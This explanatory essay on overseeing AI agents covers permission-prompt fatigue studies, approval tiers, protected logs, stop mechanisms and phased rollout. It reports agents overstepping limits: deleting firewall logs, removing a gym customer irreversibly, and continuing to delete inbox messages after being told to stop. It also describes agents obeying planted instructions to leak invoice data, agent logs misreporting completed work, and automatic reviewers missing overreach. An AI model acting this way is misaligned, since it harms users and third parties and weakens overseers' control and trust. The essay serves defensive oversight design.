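**People can miss dangerous commands when they see too many permission prompts.** In an Anthropic coding study with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a language model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

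Anthropic was making the case for the automatic reviewer, and the testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own code. But low stakes alone don't explain why rejections fell as the prompts added up. The results also show that a tired reviewer adds little, since testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer missed.

People did better with fewer prompts in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help budget for a trip. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these. When a model handled the clear cases and passed on the rest, people blocked 53.9%. Overreach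 made up more than a third of the actions, far more than in ordinary work, which probably kept people alert.

A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked only 97 of 245 overreaching actions, or about 40%. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that reached them. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment didn't test that.

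**Convincing summaries.** A reviewer who reads only the agent's account of its work is relying on the system under review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In one case, the agent's log listed three items as added to a food order, and the participant believed it even though the browser showed only two. Full logs were tiring to read, while summaries could hide mistakes. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

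An attacker who controls the agent can exploit this trust. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with a compromised agent, such as choosing a job candidate with help from an assistant biased by a note hidden in a CV. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the work and are easy to verify.

Good-looking results also make people overconfident. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people oversee a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the basic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A visible failure made them more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came directly after a visible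 failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Steps that look harmless individually can add up to harm. Suppose a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

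*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on such cases and on simpler violations. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on harmful requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
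| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the evidence in any form. The last screen's advantage over the log could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests and took twice as long as with the simplest screen. Taking that long is practical for five decisions a day but not for 500.

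### Tiers of approval

The obvious remedy is to ask people for approval less often, and only for actions that matter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise proposes assigning a form of oversight to every transfer, deletion, use of credentials, change of permissions and external message.

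The table applies this approach to six actions. Automatic actions run without review, though the system still records them. Logged actions also run immediately, but someone later reviews a sample of them. Approved actions run only after a person agrees to them, and forbidden actions are ones the agent doesn't have the access to take.

| Action | Impact | Can someone undo it? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
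| Search the user's own mail | Low | Nothing to undo | Automatic |
| Book a gym class within the permitted period | Low | Yes, by cancelling | Logged |
| Pay a new supplier $4,000 | High | Rarely | Approved |
| Install a security patch on every company computer | High | Partly, with disruption | Approved |
| Delete the firewall logs | High | No | Forbidden |
| Remove another customer from a waiting list | Moderate, and it falls on an outsider | Not by the agent | Forbidden |

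The tier depends on the setting. Installing the same patch on one test computer could be a logged action.

The fourth and fifth actions come from the agencies' example of the patching agent, which deleted the firewall logs when a malicious employee asked it to apply a patch and delete them. With the tiers above, the harness treats the request as two actions. It sends the patch to an IT administrator for approval. The deletion fails because the agent has no write access to the log system, and the harness holds the request for review, as the agencies advise. The reviewer must not be the employee who made the request, since a malicious insider would approve it. If the logs really are filling the disk, the administrator can archive them.

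The gym case happened in Australia and became public in August 2026. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The user had asked for a booking but hadn't explicitly approved this way of getting one. An approval prompt might have helped, but it would have gone to the person who wanted the class, and the customer who lost a place would still have had no say. The gym's software should therefore have refused both changes, whoever requested them.

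The approval prompts that remain should be easier to judge. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend showing whether an action is reversible and letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single step. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since users may be approving out of fatigue or time pressure. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54%, and that 81% of participants preferred it.

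An automatic reviewer can make some approval decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because version control makes such edits easy to review. A model checks riskier actions using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could make a bad action sound reasonable. In an early test, the model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic therefore advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

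### Records that explain a decision

When something goes wrong, the owner needs to know why. Running the agent again may not help, because the same prompt can produce a different action. For the patching agent, an investigator would need a record of:

- who made the request, in their exact words, and which account the agent used
- everything in the context window, including retrieved documents and memory entries, with their sources
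- the versions of the model, system prompt and tools
- each tool call, with its actual arguments and result
- the rule or person that allowed the action, and what the approval screen showed
- any handoff to another agent, with the access that went with it

Without the first item, the logs would show only that the patching agent deleted some files. The second is needed to tell whether the instruction to delete them came from an employee or a planted document. The agent's explanation is worth keeping as a clue, but it may not give the real cause of the action.

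Such records are long and repetitive, and contain private data that the owner must protect. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several organisations told NIST that standards for logging and monitoring agents are underdeveloped.

The agencies advise against giving agents write access to logs. An agent that can change its logs can erase evidence of an attack or a mistake, perhaps just to free disk space. The harness, or better still the service that carries out the action, can send each entry to a separate account that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. The agent must not have that account's credentials. A second, independent record is also useful. If an agent reports five deletions but the storage service recorded 50, someone should investigate.

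Good logs can show which step failed, but not who is responsible. The agencies want organisations to assign that responsibility clearly. Each agent could have a named owner who decides what access it gets and has the power to stop it. Blaming the employee who clicked "approve" would often be unfair and would leave a bad approval screen in place for the next employee.

### Limiting the damage

Alerts, rate limits, stop mechanisms and rollback work best together. Suppose an agent that tidies a customer database starts deleting records it should keep. The number it deletes before somebody stops it is

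deletions per minute × (minutes until an alert + minutes until someone responds).

If an agent deletes 200 records a minute, an alert goes out after five minutes, and staff respond 25 minutes later, the company loses 6,000 records. A rate limit of ten deletions a minute reduces the loss to 300. An automatic pause after 50 deletions limits the loss to 50, even if nobody responds until the next day. Staff can then restore those records from a backup.

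Detection is often the slowest part, and took three days in AISI's hacking tests. Watching an agent in real time isn't a dependable substitute. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes participants who switched between an agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

Alerts can also cause fatigue. Anthropic's automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so a person checking every block would have had 40 false alarms. Anthropic instead returns a blocked action to the agent so it can try a safer approach. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

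The stop mechanism has to work outside the model. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. A reliable stop ends the agent's process and cancels its credentials. This may leave a job half finished, for example with a payment made but no order recorded, so staff need the logs to find out which steps ran.

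Rollback can restore a database, but it can't recall an email or recover a payment, so irreversible actions should either require human approval or be forbidden. The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of the agent. If an update caused the agent to delete data, restoring the data but not the earlier version could let the agent delete it again.

### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

The agencies advise increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and continuously evaluating the agent to decide when to expand or reduce them. Anthropic told NIST that it first released its browsing agent to about 1,000 subscribers, then used what it learned to build safeguards before opening the agent to all paying customers.

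A company could introduce a refund agent in four stages:

1. The agent drafts refunds, and an employee issues them.
2. The agent issues refunds after an employee approves each one.
3. The agent issues refunds of up to $50 by itself, within a daily total, and staff check a sample.
4. The company raises the limit or adds other kinds of refund.

The company needs to review enough cases before each move. If careful reviewers find no serious errors in *n* cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. That limit is 1% after 300 clean cases, which take 15 working days at 20 refunds a day, and 0.1% after 3,000, which take 150 days. The shorter trial may be enough when the worst mistake costs $50. Neither trial measures resistance to attackers, which requires separate tests.

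Before the third stage, staff should also reconstruct a few decisions from the logs, stop the agent in a drill and restore data from a backup. A high approval rate in the second stage is weak evidence that the agent is ready, because tired reviewers may approve requests they should reject. The company can check for this by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that reviewers should reject, as Anthropic did in its study.

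A company should scale back an agent's rollout more quickly than it expands it. Sensible reasons to scale back include an unapproved irreversible action, a gap in the logs or a sudden rise in blocked actions. The agent should also go back a stage when the company changes its model or gives it new tools, since the earlier results came from a different system.

### The dispute over low-risk tasks

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks because standards and testing methods are immature. Until these improve, they argue, organisations should expect surprises and put reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also suggest looking for safer alternatives first, including dropping repetitive work that has little value.

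Companies that use agents more widely report benefits. Anthropic says that Adobe uses its automatic mode to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and that Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. Business users of the mode produced about 25% more code changes than others, but more productive teams may have been quicker to adopt it. Anthropic sells the product and chose these examples, which don't include failure rates.

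They are also closer to the agencies' advice than they first appear. Adobe's engineers review finished changes. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding returns to manual review when the work affects other teams. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Trade groups object mainly to binding rules. Cybersecurity Dive reports that TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned NIST that premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before the field knows what works best. Two banking associations asked for voluntary guidance that companies can tailor to their risks. The agencies' guidance is also voluntary, and it recommends matching safeguards to risk. It describes approval procedures for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only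 low-risk work. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised starting with lower-risk uses and expanding as confidence grows, which makes the restriction to low-risk work look more like a starting point than a permanent limit.

A company has good reason to follow the strict version until it has protected logs, a tested stop mechanism and working backups. It can then reasonably give agents more freedom with reversible work, such as code that someone reviews before release. There is a much weaker case for letting agents make large payments or permanently delete records unattended, because both human and automatic reviewers miss dangerous actions.

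Risk is also hard to judge from the task alone. Almost anyone would call booking a gym class low-risk, yet the assistant could change other customers' places. Before calling a task low-risk, an owner has to consider everything the agent could do with its access, including things nobody would think to ask for.
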